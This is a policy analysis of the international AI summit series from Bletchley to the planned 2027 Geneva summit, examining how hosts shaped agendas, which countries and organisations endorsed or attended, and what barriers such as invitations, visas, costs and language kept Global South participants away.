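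The summits still had their organisers but had lost their most powerful supporter. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the American and Chinese delegations were both much smaller in A Coruña than in Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text at the close. Ten more have endorsed it since, but the total is still almost 30% below Seoul's.

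American disengagement explains some of this fall, but it's hard to say how much. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn likewise thought it was difficult for governments to commit to principles that the great powers might oppose. But Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The hosts had also postponed the summit from September 2025, and RSIS thought some momentum had been lost in the delay.

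REAIM (2026) is more detailed than one might expect from a weakened process. It asks governments to keep audit trails, report incidents, consider appointing a chief responsible AI officer and explore arrangements for communicating in a crisis. It also mentions that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace testing methods.

Many of the measures, including legal reviews, training for users, and testing for defined uses, closely resemble those in the American declaration of 2023. The declaration may not be their source, because NATO had similar principles and many of the endorsers are NATO members. Still, ideas the Pentagon once promoted continue to have international support without American backing. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that middle powers use the summits to take over some of the practical training and exchange that the declaration's working groups had begun.

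Britain endorsed the A Coruña text, as did Australia, Canada and Ireland, although the United States did not. A year earlier in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit declaration. Britain evidently can choose to sign a non-binding text on AI without the United States, even on a subject so closely tied to their military alliance.

The United Nations has also taken up the subject. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea brought the summits' ideas to the General Assembly in 2024, and the United States supported their resolution. In October 2025 the United States voted against the next one, objecting that it might lead to "a global governance regime". The Assembly adopted it anyway, and governments met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first UN meeting on military AI in general (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

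The Assembly decides by majority vote, so the American "no" counted as only one vote there, but the United States can block a treaty in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, however little interest it takes in the summits. RSIS noted that the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of whether there would be a fourth.

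## How France, India and Switzerland have used the host's role

Since Seoul, three countries that are not mainly English-speaking have taken on hosting the summits on civil AI: France in 2025, India in 2026 and Switzerland for 2027. The agenda changed each time, as would be expected if the host controls it, but that doesn't prove that the hosts changed it. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so American pressure could also explain a later retreat from safety.

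### France makes safety part of one track in five

In France's case, the organisers settled the main change before Trump returned. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a post for the British research group GovAI, described the programme while his administration was still "incoming". It had five tracks:

- public interest AI
- the future of work
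- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance of AI

France made the safety work from Bletchley and Seoul part of the "trust" track, one of five at the Paris summit. Frontier AI safety had been the whole subject of the Bletchley summit fifteen months earlier.

The French Foreign Ministry also set three objectives for the summit: giving many users access to independent, safe and reliable AI, making AI less harmful to the environment, and making global governance of AI effective and inclusive. Safety remained as a quality of the AI that people should be able to use, but none of the objectives was about misuse or loss of control, the two risks Britain chose in 2023.

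India helped prepare this agenda. Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier of the French Foreign Ministry chaired the working group on governance. They reported in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. It must therefore have started around the middle of 2024, well before the American election. Its members looked for points of consensus on everything from technical standards to public policy, a much broader task than anything Britain had proposed.

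France also invited far more people. Dennis and colleagues counted about 90 invited countries and nearly 1,000 guests, including artists and heads of think tanks. They also counted two "science days", a "cultural weekend" and dozens of side events around the two official days. According to the French government, more than 700 people and organisations took part in the five working groups.

French diplomacy probably also helped to bring China back. Macron and Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, confirming that China would take part in the Paris summit, and the French organisers visited Beijing that November. China endorsed the Paris text after endorsing neither of the Seoul texts.

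### What people asked for before Paris, and what they got

Five French and international organisations, including Sciences Po and the civic technology company Make.org, ran two open consultations before the summit, between September and December 2024 according to *Consultations ahead of the AI Summit*. One was for experts and civil society groups. The other was for the general public and had support from the insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent, among others.

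*What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports that 11,661 people took part in the public consultation, making 649 proposals and casting about 121,000 votes. An algorithm then grouped the most popular proposals into themes. Monitoring AI's expansion and defining its role in society received 86% agreement, and harmonising ethics and global governance received 85%. Because the participants chose to take part, they may not represent the wider public, but the results suggest that those who voted wanted more oversight.

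The summit gave them more on global governance than on monitoring. The Paris statement supported a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel, but the drafters removed a commitment to monitor how companies kept their promises from Bletchley and Seoul. That commitment was narrower than monitoring AI's place in society, but it was the most concrete form of monitoring proposed.

The most visible new project was a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides*, its founders wanted to connect public and private efforts and reduce digital divides. But most of the headlines about money concerned investment in the AI industry. Two Swiss ministries wrote in a 2025 draft paper for their government that the main participants had outbid each other with promises worth hundreds of billions. They thought one of the summit's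 main purposes had been to present France as an innovative technology centre.

The Paris programme worried people who had wanted different things from Bletchley. Dennis and colleagues warned beforehand that a wider scope could dilute the work on safety. They hoped that companies would report on their safety frameworks in Paris and that more Chinese companies would sign up. Afterwards, New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* quoted Nicolás Grossman, who directs a global index on responsible AI, on warnings that ethics and human rights had also lost priority. In 2023, critics had usually complained that catastrophic risks drew attention away from present harms, but in Paris investment and adoption drew attention away from both.

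### India's seven themes

India had a year to change the agenda again. Its organisers called the meeting the AI Impact Summit and built it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or themes. The New Delhi Declaration has a section on each theme, and each section mentions at least one voluntary initiative. The table is based on the text published by the AI Impact Summit.

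| Theme | Initiative | What governments did with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, on access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation | Took note |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI in other regions | Took note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note | Recognised its development |
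| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions, for pooling research capabilities | Took note |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge about adopting AI | Took note of its development |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers, and a playbook on workforce development | Took note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI, and a playbook on resilient infrastructure | Recognised the principles, took note of the playbook |

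In diplomatic language, a government that "takes note" of something neither approves nor rejects it. A country could therefore endorse the declaration without supporting the charter on access to AI, probably the initiative closest to what poorer countries wanted. The declaration sets no budget or deadline for the initiatives and names no organisation to run them.

The themes still differ greatly from Britain's. Governments called affordable internet connections a prerequisite for using AI, and wanted to train public officials and remove barriers to AI research infrastructure. A health ministry in a country with few data centres would find more of interest here than in the Bletchley Declaration, although it would find no funding.

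Speakers often used the word "sovereignty", but it appears only once in the declaration, where governments promise to work on a shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase protects governments from interference but doesn't give them the computers, data or models they would need to depend less on foreign companies.

India also got AI companies to make voluntary commitments outside the declaration, including one on testing their models in many languages. Such testing matters because joint tests led by Singapore had found that models' safeguards were often weaker outside English. The declaration never mentions language, although the Paris statement had included linguistic diversity.

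### Ninety countries behind one text

The first 88 endorsements came from 86 countries and two international organisations, but some reports described all 88 as countries. The Indian foreign ministry's list has since grown to 92 names, 90 of them countries.

Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Turkey are on the New Delhi list. The other 64 countries on the list are new since Bletchley. They include Bangladesh, Bolivia, Ethiopia, Fiji, Senegal and Uzbekistan, none of which Britain had invited in 2023. Most of India's neighbours endorsed the text, though Pakistan did not.

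Although the summit was held in the Global South, countries from the Global South did not dominate the list of endorsers. Europe accounted for more of the list's growth than the speeches about a new world order suggested. All 27 EU members endorsed the declaration, compared with six at Bletchley. Twelve of Africa's 54 countries endorsed it, up from three, but Nigeria and South Africa did not.

New Delhi was also the first summit since Bletchley at which the United States and China endorsed the same text. Russia and Ukraine both endorsed it, as did Iran and Israel. This is a diplomatic success for India, but it also reflects how uncontroversial the text is. Governments this hostile to each other can agree that training and energy efficiency matter, but they would struggle to agree on who may inspect a powerful AI model.

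### The complaints about New Delhi

The fullest criticism comes from Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution. They welcomed the less Western agenda but thought the organisers had included civil society mainly for show.

Much of the critics' evidence concerns the programme. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, pointed out in New Delhi that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of large technology companies were there. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room as the last session of the last day. Amber Sinha, writing in Tech Policy Press, used an analysis of the agenda by the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, to argue that a summit about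 "democratization" had left little room for redistributing power or holding anyone accountable. The word "accountability" does not appear in the summit's declaration, which supports his second point.

On the same panel, Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a book about OpenAI, worried that companies were taking control of terms such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". She cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who says he supports regulation but in her view means voluntary standards. At the summit, Altman also played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human takes a lot of energy too. Alanoca and Okolo argued that such comparisons go unchallenged when civil society isn't present.

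They applied a similar argument to sovereignty. A few companies sell closed systems in which one provider controls the model, the platform, the price and the safeguards. A government does not become more independent by building public services on a system it cannot audit, regardless of the declaration's wording. This directly challenges the American position in New Delhi, where Kratsios had defined sovereignty as owning and using the best technology available.

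The summit's dates also kept some people away. It ran from 16 to 20 February, the week of both Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The clash might have been avoidable, since Indian officials had told the Swiss government in the spring of 2025 that the summit would take place at the beginning of February. China and several mainly Muslim countries still endorsed the declaration, so the dates probably did more harm to individual researchers and campaigners than to governments.

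Other critics would complain that India left too little room for safety. Only one of the seven themes covered security and trust, and the declaration doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report or the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. Alanoca and Okolo, who mostly write about AI's social effects, saw the same "clear move away from governance and safety" towards innovation and national champions. They noticed that specialists in AI safety and ethics were increasingly meeting at side events, such as AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium. These events keep the specialists in touch with each other, but ministers don't negotiate there.

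The organisers can reasonably answer some of this criticism. New Delhi was the first summit in the series that people could attend without an invitation, and Nelson praised it for that. For many countries, the most pressing problem with AI is that their citizens lack access to it, and an agenda about catastrophic risks offers them little. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, had argued that safety and inclusion belong together. Three times as many countries endorsed India's text as had endorsed Britain's, and they included all the major powers.

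This is a better answer to the complaint about safety than to the one about civil society. A host can sensibly decide that access matters more than frontier risks. But admitting several hundred thousand visitors doesn't explain why campaigners couldn't speak in the important sessions, and India would not have lost any endorsements by giving them a few places on the fourth day.

### Geneva on a small budget

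The best account of how a host helps choose its successor is UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a released file of internal papers from the Swiss ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs. The papers, dated May and December 2025, describe an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, and state that the 2027 venue was India's decision.

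Switzerland campaigned to host the 2027 summit. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, had already expressed interest at Bletchley. Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024 and knew that other countries also wanted to host. The December draft set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for the bid, including a stand and a Swiss event in New Delhi, and Switzerland co-chaired some of India's preparatory work. Three weeks before the New Delhi summit, the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) still described the decision as open. A country that wants to host therefore has good reason not to criticise the current host's agenda.

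The ministries said openly that they wanted to use the host's role to show off Swiss research, encourage small companies to use AI and protect Geneva's position as a base for international organisations. They feared that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York, that governments in the Gulf and Europe were courting the organisations based in Geneva, and that American policy was shrinking them. President Parmelin made the case more cheerfully in New Delhi, calling Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism", Swissinfo (2026) reported.

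The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) outlines the programme. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and it has two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, will coordinate the preparations. The outline would fit almost any discussion of AI, and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says it is deliberately open because the field changes so quickly. Still, the official aims again include the word "safe", which was absent from the New Delhi text.

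Swiss officials have emphasized different aims for the summit to different audiences. The Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025) mentioned a chance to highlight international law and fundamental rights. In July 2026, Rösti told a UN meeting in Geneva that participation by all, including developing countries, would be one of the summit's themes, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Two months later, he told a business audience in Bern that the most important aim was to show that Switzerland was the best place to invest in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

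Switzerland's approach to governance is clearer. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who led negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, compared AI to engines in his speech *From New Delhi to Geneva* (Schneider, 2026). He argued that no single institution governs engines, but thousands of technical, legal and social rules govern the machines they power, the drivers and the roads. He expected AI to need a similar mixture, including binding agreements. He gave the speech in New Delhi on 20 February, the day Kratsios rejected global governance of AI there.

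Money limits all these plans. The Swiss papers put Britain's spending on its summit at about 43 million francs. One draft puts France's at 13 million euros, excluding security, and the other at about 11 million francs. Switzerland planned to spend about 5 million francs, but the planned amount had risen to about 6 million by August 2026.

To keep costs down, the ministries proposed a meeting of ministers instead of heads of government, whose security would have cost several million francs more. They also wanted to hold it next to AI for Good, the yearly conference of the UN's telecommunications agency in Geneva. They accepted that a meeting of ministers would attract less attention.

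The budget also affects who can come. In the December draft, entry to the main summit was by invitation only, with catering for about 2,200 people, although the organisers hoped to bring more than 10,000 to Geneva over the week. They set aside 30,000 francs, less than 1% of the total, for the expenses of important outside participants such as speakers. The evening reception for ordinary visitors was to cost five times as much. Alanoca and Okolo had asked for meaningful support for people who cannot easily afford Geneva or get a visa. The 30,000 francs would pay for perhaps a dozen people from other continents, so any serious support would need other funding.

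By December 2025, sponsors including Swiss cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs, about half of the summit's budget. In return for 250,000 francs or more, a sponsor would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme, six places at the main summit and two at a dinner for senior executives. The government has since said that financial contributions will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. It can probably keep that promise for the declaration, but keeping it for the agenda is harder if sponsors can buy some of the seats on official panels.

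The organisers' approach to sponsorship may limit foreign influence. They approached Swiss bodies first and required every sponsor to have a sufficient connection with Switzerland. This favours Swiss companies over American ones, but it doesn't exclude American companies with large Swiss offices, and IBM was among those that had expressed interest. The business association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, wrote in *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* that it expects to "contribute directly to shaping" the summit.

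Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on an early consultation, which included a round table with Swiss officials and 52 substantive written submissions. The contributors were tired of summits that produce principles without carrying them out. They asked for a few practical results, such as audit templates and pilot projects, and for openness about how the organisers set the agenda and choose participants. They also wanted Global South countries involved in the preparation as well as the summit itself.

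The people who answered a Swiss call for ideas cannot speak for the countries they wanted to include. One of their two main subjects, military AI and autonomous weapons, would also be awkward for the host. They wanted it discussed in Geneva, the home of the laws of war, although the summit series has always left it out.

### What a new host can change

France is the best evidence that hosts control the agenda. It replaced a programme about frontier safety with one about work, culture, public services and governance, although the Biden administration was still in office, supported AI safety and had not asked for the change. India's case is less clear, because its emphasis on access and development also suited Washington.

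The hosts changed the size and tone of the summits as easily as the subject. Britain, France and India also used the summits to advertise their own AI industries. Sunak claimed that Britain ranked third in the world, France announced investments, and Rösti's speech in Bern promoted Switzerland in much the same way.

No host has made the declaration binding, and a host that tried would probably lose the signatures it most wanted. A host also cannot commit the next host to its positions. France supported UN bodies, for example, but the New Delhi text did not include that support.

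The hosts have also done little to reduce the influence of American companies. India chose the themes of its summit, but the best-known picture of the event shows the heads of two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, failing to hold hands. Governments want to use these companies' models, and building an alternative would take them much longer than moving a summit to another continent. Any host that wants attention for its summit also has a reason to invite the companies' leaders.

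The Geneva summit will be a clearer test of the host's power than the New Delhi summit was. The Trump administration will still be in office, and Swiss officials want to discuss safe use, human rights and international rules, all of which it dislikes. If those subjects reach the final text with American support, Switzerland will have shown that a host can change the American position. Its small budget would be a poor excuse for confining them to speeches, because including them in a declaration costs nothing.

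## Who attends, and what keeps others away

Britain published lists of the governments and other organisations that attended the Bletchley and Seoul summits. For Paris and New Delhi, the public lists cover only the countries and international bodies that endorsed the declarations.

### Companies, universities and campaign groups

The UK government last updated its list of participants in the Bletchley summit on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit. Apart from the host, the list contains 27 governments, 7 multilateral organisations, 40 industry bodies, and 46 academic and civil society bodies. About 150 people attended, so most of these governments and organisations can't have sent more than one or two people.

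Of the 46 academic and civil society bodies, 22 have their headquarters in the United States and 13 in the United Kingdom, a combined 76%. Those 35 include Real ML, whose base is unclear, and the total is 34 without it. Groups with offices in several countries, such as the Carnegie Endowment and the Mozilla Foundation, count as American, and Cohere for AI counts as Canadian because its parent company is. The list has three entries for parts of Oxford University and two for Stanford, and merging them gives 32 of 43, or 74%. None of these choices changes the share much.

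The industry list looks similar. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* counted 20 of the 40 bodies as American. A recount gives 21, a difference probably due to one borderline case, such as Hugging Face, which has French founders and a New York headquarters. Another nine were British.

The table combines both kinds of organisation and compares them with the UK Government's list for Seoul. Google DeepMind counts as British at Bletchley, where it had its own entry, and as American in Seoul, where it shared one with Google.

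| Headquarters | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 43 (50%) | 12 (44%) |
| United Kingdom | 22 (26%) | 1 (4%) |
| Canada | 4 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| China | 4 (5%) | 3 (11%) |
| Republic of Korea | 2 (2%) | 6 (22%) |
| Elsewhere | 11 (13%) | 3 (11%) |
| Total | 86 | 27 |

Between the Bletchley and Seoul summits, the British share of organisations fell sharply and the Korean share rose almost to Britain's earlier level. Most of Britain's presence at Bletchley therefore probably came from hosting it. The American share hardly changed, although neither summit was in the United States. Each organisation in Seoul accounts for almost four percentage points because there were only 27, but the British and Korean changes are far too large to be explained by the small number.

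Mainly English-speaking countries had a much larger share of the organisations at Bletchley than of the governments. They accounted for six of the 28 governments (21%), including the host, and 70 of the 86 organisations (81%).

Only three of those 86 organisations came from the Global South, excluding China: the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, Rise Networks in Nigeria, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body that British officials listed under civil society. No such organisations attended the Seoul summit. Neither list includes an Indian organisation from outside government, even though India's government attended both summits and hosted its own less than two years after Seoul.

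### Governments by region

The regional mix of governments depends on whether one counts attendance or endorsements. The British list of attendees at the AI Seoul Summit has 20 governments, of which one is African (Rwanda) and none is Latin American. The summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) was endorsed by 27 countries, of which three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two are Latin American (Chile and Mexico).

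Either several governments endorsed the text without attending the summit, or the attendance list is incomplete, even though officials updated it three weeks afterward. At Bletchley, only Chile endorsed the declaration without being on the attendance list.

Endorsements, at least, are available for all four summits. The table sorts them by UN regional group, with each group's share of the 193 UN members in brackets. "Western Europe and others" includes Australia, Canada, Israel, New Zealand, Turkey and the United States. The Paris column uses the list from the Prime Minister of Canada, and the New Delhi column uses the current list from the AI Impact Summit (2026).

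| UN regional group | Bletchley | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa (28%) | 3 (11%) | 3 (11%) | 7 (12%) | 12 (13%) |
| Asia-Pacific (28%) | 9 (32%) | 8 (30%) | 11 (19%) | 24 (27%) |
| Latin America and Caribbean (17%) | 2 (7%) | 2 (7%) | 4 (7%) | 13 (14%) |
| Eastern Europe (12%) | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 14 (24%) | 16 (18%) |
| Western Europe and others (15%) | 13 (46%) | 13 (48%) | 21 (36%) | 25 (28%) |
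| Total | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |

The Paris total includes the Vatican, which belongs to no regional group.

Africa's share of the endorsing countries rose only from 11% at Bletchley to 13% in New Delhi. Most of the countries added in Paris were European. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean stayed at 7% until New Delhi, where it doubled. Asia-Pacific is the only group whose share in New Delhi was close to its share of UN members. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries to have endorsed all four texts.

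Hosts seem to bring in countries they already have ties with. The new African endorsers in Paris were Djibouti, Morocco, Senegal and South Africa, and all but South Africa use French widely. In New Delhi, six of the eight new African endorsers belonged, like India, to the Commonwealth, the association of mostly former British territories.

Even so, African observers were disappointed with New Delhi. CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit*, a commentary from an African digital policy organisation, contrasted the limited African presence with the large delegations from technology companies and governments of the Global North. It counted 11 African endorsers, one fewer than the current list, and suggested that India had either consulted Africans too little or chosen an agenda that did not match their priorities.

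Latin American groups had a similar complaint about Paris. TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group whose director attended, wrote in *AI Action Summit* that Latin America was largely absent and that the African Union's presence was notable. It also quoted Derechos Digitales, another Latin American group, which found that most representatives came from Europe and North America.

### The 118 countries outside

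The best-known figure on exclusion comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). This group of experts, which the UN formed in October 2023, compared seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
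- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024)

It found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven, while the G7 members had joined all of them.

The figure of 118 depends on what the advisory body counted. It left out UN texts, including UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and all regional initiatives. It also did not count a country as involved just because the EU or the African Union was. The body went on to recommend a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue, and a large gap outside the UN supported its case for them. Still, the sample included the fairly broad principles of the OECD and G20, and almost nine in ten African countries had joined none of the sampled initiatives.

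The Paris and New Delhi declarations came later. Checking their endorsers against the members of the seven initiatives gives the following picture.

| UN regional group | Members | In none of the seven by 2024 | Have since endorsed Paris or New Delhi | Still outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 15 | 29 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 7 | 18 |
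| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 118 | 31 | 87 |

Only five of the 31 newcomers joined in Paris, which left 113 countries outside. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credited India and the African Union with an active role in Paris but likewise said that over 100 countries still had no meaningful voice. The other 26 newcomers, among them Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Fiji and Paraguay, joined in New Delhi.

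The number of countries still outside may be slightly too high. TEDIC reported that Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica and Panama signed the Paris statement on the summit's second day, although none of them is on the official list. If they did sign, the number falls to 83.

A more serious problem is that those who endorse the New Delhi text commit to almost nothing. Bhutan now counts as a participant, but that is weak evidence that it has any influence.

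Lack of interest does not explain why so many countries are missing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. That is 45 more than the number of countries that backed the New Delhi Declaration. At the end of that month, Reuters reported that developing countries wanted a greater role in shaping the rules, in a story carried by Dunya News as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026).

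### Invitations, visas and fares

Before the Paris summit, Podar, Baffour and colleagues, a group of youth campaigners mostly from the Global South, suggested three reasons why a government might be absent from a summit (*Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*). The host might not have invited it, it might lack the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda might not cover its concerns. They did not try to work out which reason mattered most, but the later summits allow a rough test.

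At Bletchley and in Seoul, the missing invitation explains nearly everything. Britain kept the first summit small on purpose, and a government without an invitation could not come. This explanation became much weaker after 2024. France invited about 90 countries and India opened its doors to the public. About 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*. (It is a coincidence that this matches the UN figure.)

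People outside government still had trouble getting invitations. *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab, an American research group, described tickets for Paris as extremely difficult for civil society organisations to get.

Late invitations can keep away people who need a visa. Guests from outside government learned that they were going to Bletchley a month or less beforehand, while British visas were taking about three weeks on average. A researcher in Washington didn't need a visa, but one in Nairobi who applied on the day the invitation arrived would have had perhaps a week to spare.

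The number of people kept away by visas is hard to estimate because the hosts have not published figures on refusals or delays. Alanoca and Okolo, who raised the problem, gave no numbers either. Late invitations to Bletchley put some guests at a disadvantage, but the timing does not show how many of them stayed at home.

None of the six hosts up to 2028 is in Africa or the Americas, so a campaigner from Lagos or Asunción faces the cost of an intercontinental flight for every summit. A participant in New Delhi told Devex that people with time and resources had dominated earlier efforts to set standards, and that those efforts tended to exclude experts from the Global South (*The global south demands a voice on AI at India summit*).

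Moving the summit makes it cheaper to attend for people who live near the new location. *What Is at Stake as Global Leaders Gather for India's AI Summit* (Bansal, 2026) reported over 35,000 registrations from more than 100 countries as the New Delhi summit opened. Indian start-ups could get there cheaply, but for a start-up from Paraguay the trip was no cheaper than going to the Paris summit.

### Small ministries and short deadlines

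Endorsing a declaration takes much less work than negotiating one, but someone still has to read the drafts, consult other ministries and answer in time. For Paris, the Council of the European Union gave EU governments less than two days to approve the final statement. They could do this because their staff had already discussed earlier drafts. A ministry with one official for all digital policy would have found it difficult.

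Many governments have no AI policy for their officials to work from. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists 13 African countries that had a national AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. It found no standalone framework for governing AI in any of 14 Pacific island countries, though Fiji planned to have one by 2027 and Papua New Guinea was finishing its own. Fiji is the only Pacific island country that has endorsed a summit declaration.

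African countries with an AI strategy are more likely to have endorsed a summit text, which is what we would expect if capacity affects attendance. Seven of the 13 countries with a strategy (Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and Senegal) have endorsed at least one of the four texts, compared with eight of the other 41 (54% against 20%). The strategy itself may not explain the difference, because a government that cares about AI will probably both write a strategy and go to summits.

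Limited capacity does not seem to prevent most African governments from reviewing and endorsing a text on AI. Okolo and Raji reported that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the AI declaration from a summit in Kigali, which Rwanda hosted in April 2025, two months after the Paris summit. By comparison, seven African countries endorsed the Paris text, and twelve later endorsed the one from New Delhi.

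The Kigali summit was closer to African governments, had the backing of the African Union and the regional body Smart Africa, and focused on jobs for Africa's young workforce. Its declaration also came with a proposal for a $60 billion African AI fund. The effects of these differences can't be separated. But New Delhi also had an agenda built around access and development, and it attracted only five more African endorsers than Paris. A more relevant agenda doesn't seem to be enough without the regional organisations that get governments to sign.

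### Documents and talks in English

The summits run largely in English, even when the host works in another language. EU governments received a draft statement for the AI Action Summit in Paris that was marked as originally in English. At the end of the summit's first day, President Macron told the audience that he would say a few words in French and then switch to English (Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). A year later, the draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) opened with a Sanskrit motto and continued in English.

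The French president's office published a French version of the Paris statement, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), on the summit's last day. Nobody could change the wording by then, so the translation helped people read the statement but not influence it. The United Nations offers its advisory body's report in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. A host that sets up an organising team for one summit is unlikely to provide as many translations.

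How much the language barrier matters probably depends on the guest. Foreign ministries employ diplomats who routinely negotiate in English, and there is no evidence that a government has missed a summit because of the language. For researchers and campaigners, the effect starts much earlier. Okolo and Raji pointed out that many of the top AI degree programmes are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that teaching is usually in English. People who could not study in English are therefore less likely to become experts whom organisers invite.

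### No access to the models

A government can attend every session on frontier AI and still depend on others for nearly everything it knows about the models. In Seoul, ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". Most of the world's leading models are developed in the United States and none in Rwanda, which endorsed the same sentence.

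Unequal access to computing power is part of the problem. According to Okolo and Raji, almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, while only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Delegates at an AI conference in Shanghai warned in July 2026 that advanced computing was becoming concentrated in rich economies (Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

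Podar and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy than building data centres. The AI safety institutes of rich countries would share their safety evaluations with governments in the Global South before companies deployed the models there. The governments could then object if, say, nobody had tested a model in a language their citizens speak. Companies might resist sharing results on unreleased models that widely, but institutes could still share results on models that are already public.

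Ministers without access have no test results of their own to compare with those of a company or a British institute. This limits what they can say at a summit, but it probably doesn't stop many of them from attending.

### Attending without influence

Inviting more people to a summit doesn't necessarily give more people influence over it. According to DFRLab, governments at the Paris summit did not deal directly with the other guests on the first day and met behind closed doors on the second. Only governments had a say in the declaration, and its text was nearly final before the summit opened, so hardly any of the roughly 1,000 guests could have changed it by attending.

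Anyone who wanted to influence the text had to do so in the months before. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* found that governments gradually opened the series to researchers and civil society, which helped bring subjects such as equity and sovereignty into the discussions. But these groups still had little power over agendas and outcomes, and the working groups for Paris had only a "variable impact".

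Counting the countries present can also overstate the influence of smaller governments. TEDIC noted that Brazil, Chile and Costa Rica attended the Paris summit but had minimal effect on its agenda. Okolo and Raji argued that inclusion should mean helping to create an agreement rather than signing it after others have drafted it.

Campaigners may find it easy to attend the Geneva summit but hard to get a speaking slot there, too. Switzerland considered holding the summit alongside the UN's AI for Good conference, where almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, according to Alanoca and Okolo.

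A count of governments can also miss people who attended. TEDIC's director went to Paris from Paraguay although her government took no part in the declaration. Paraguay endorsed the New Delhi text a year later. CIPESA complained that African campaigners and academics had been on the margins at that summit, regardless of what their governments signed.

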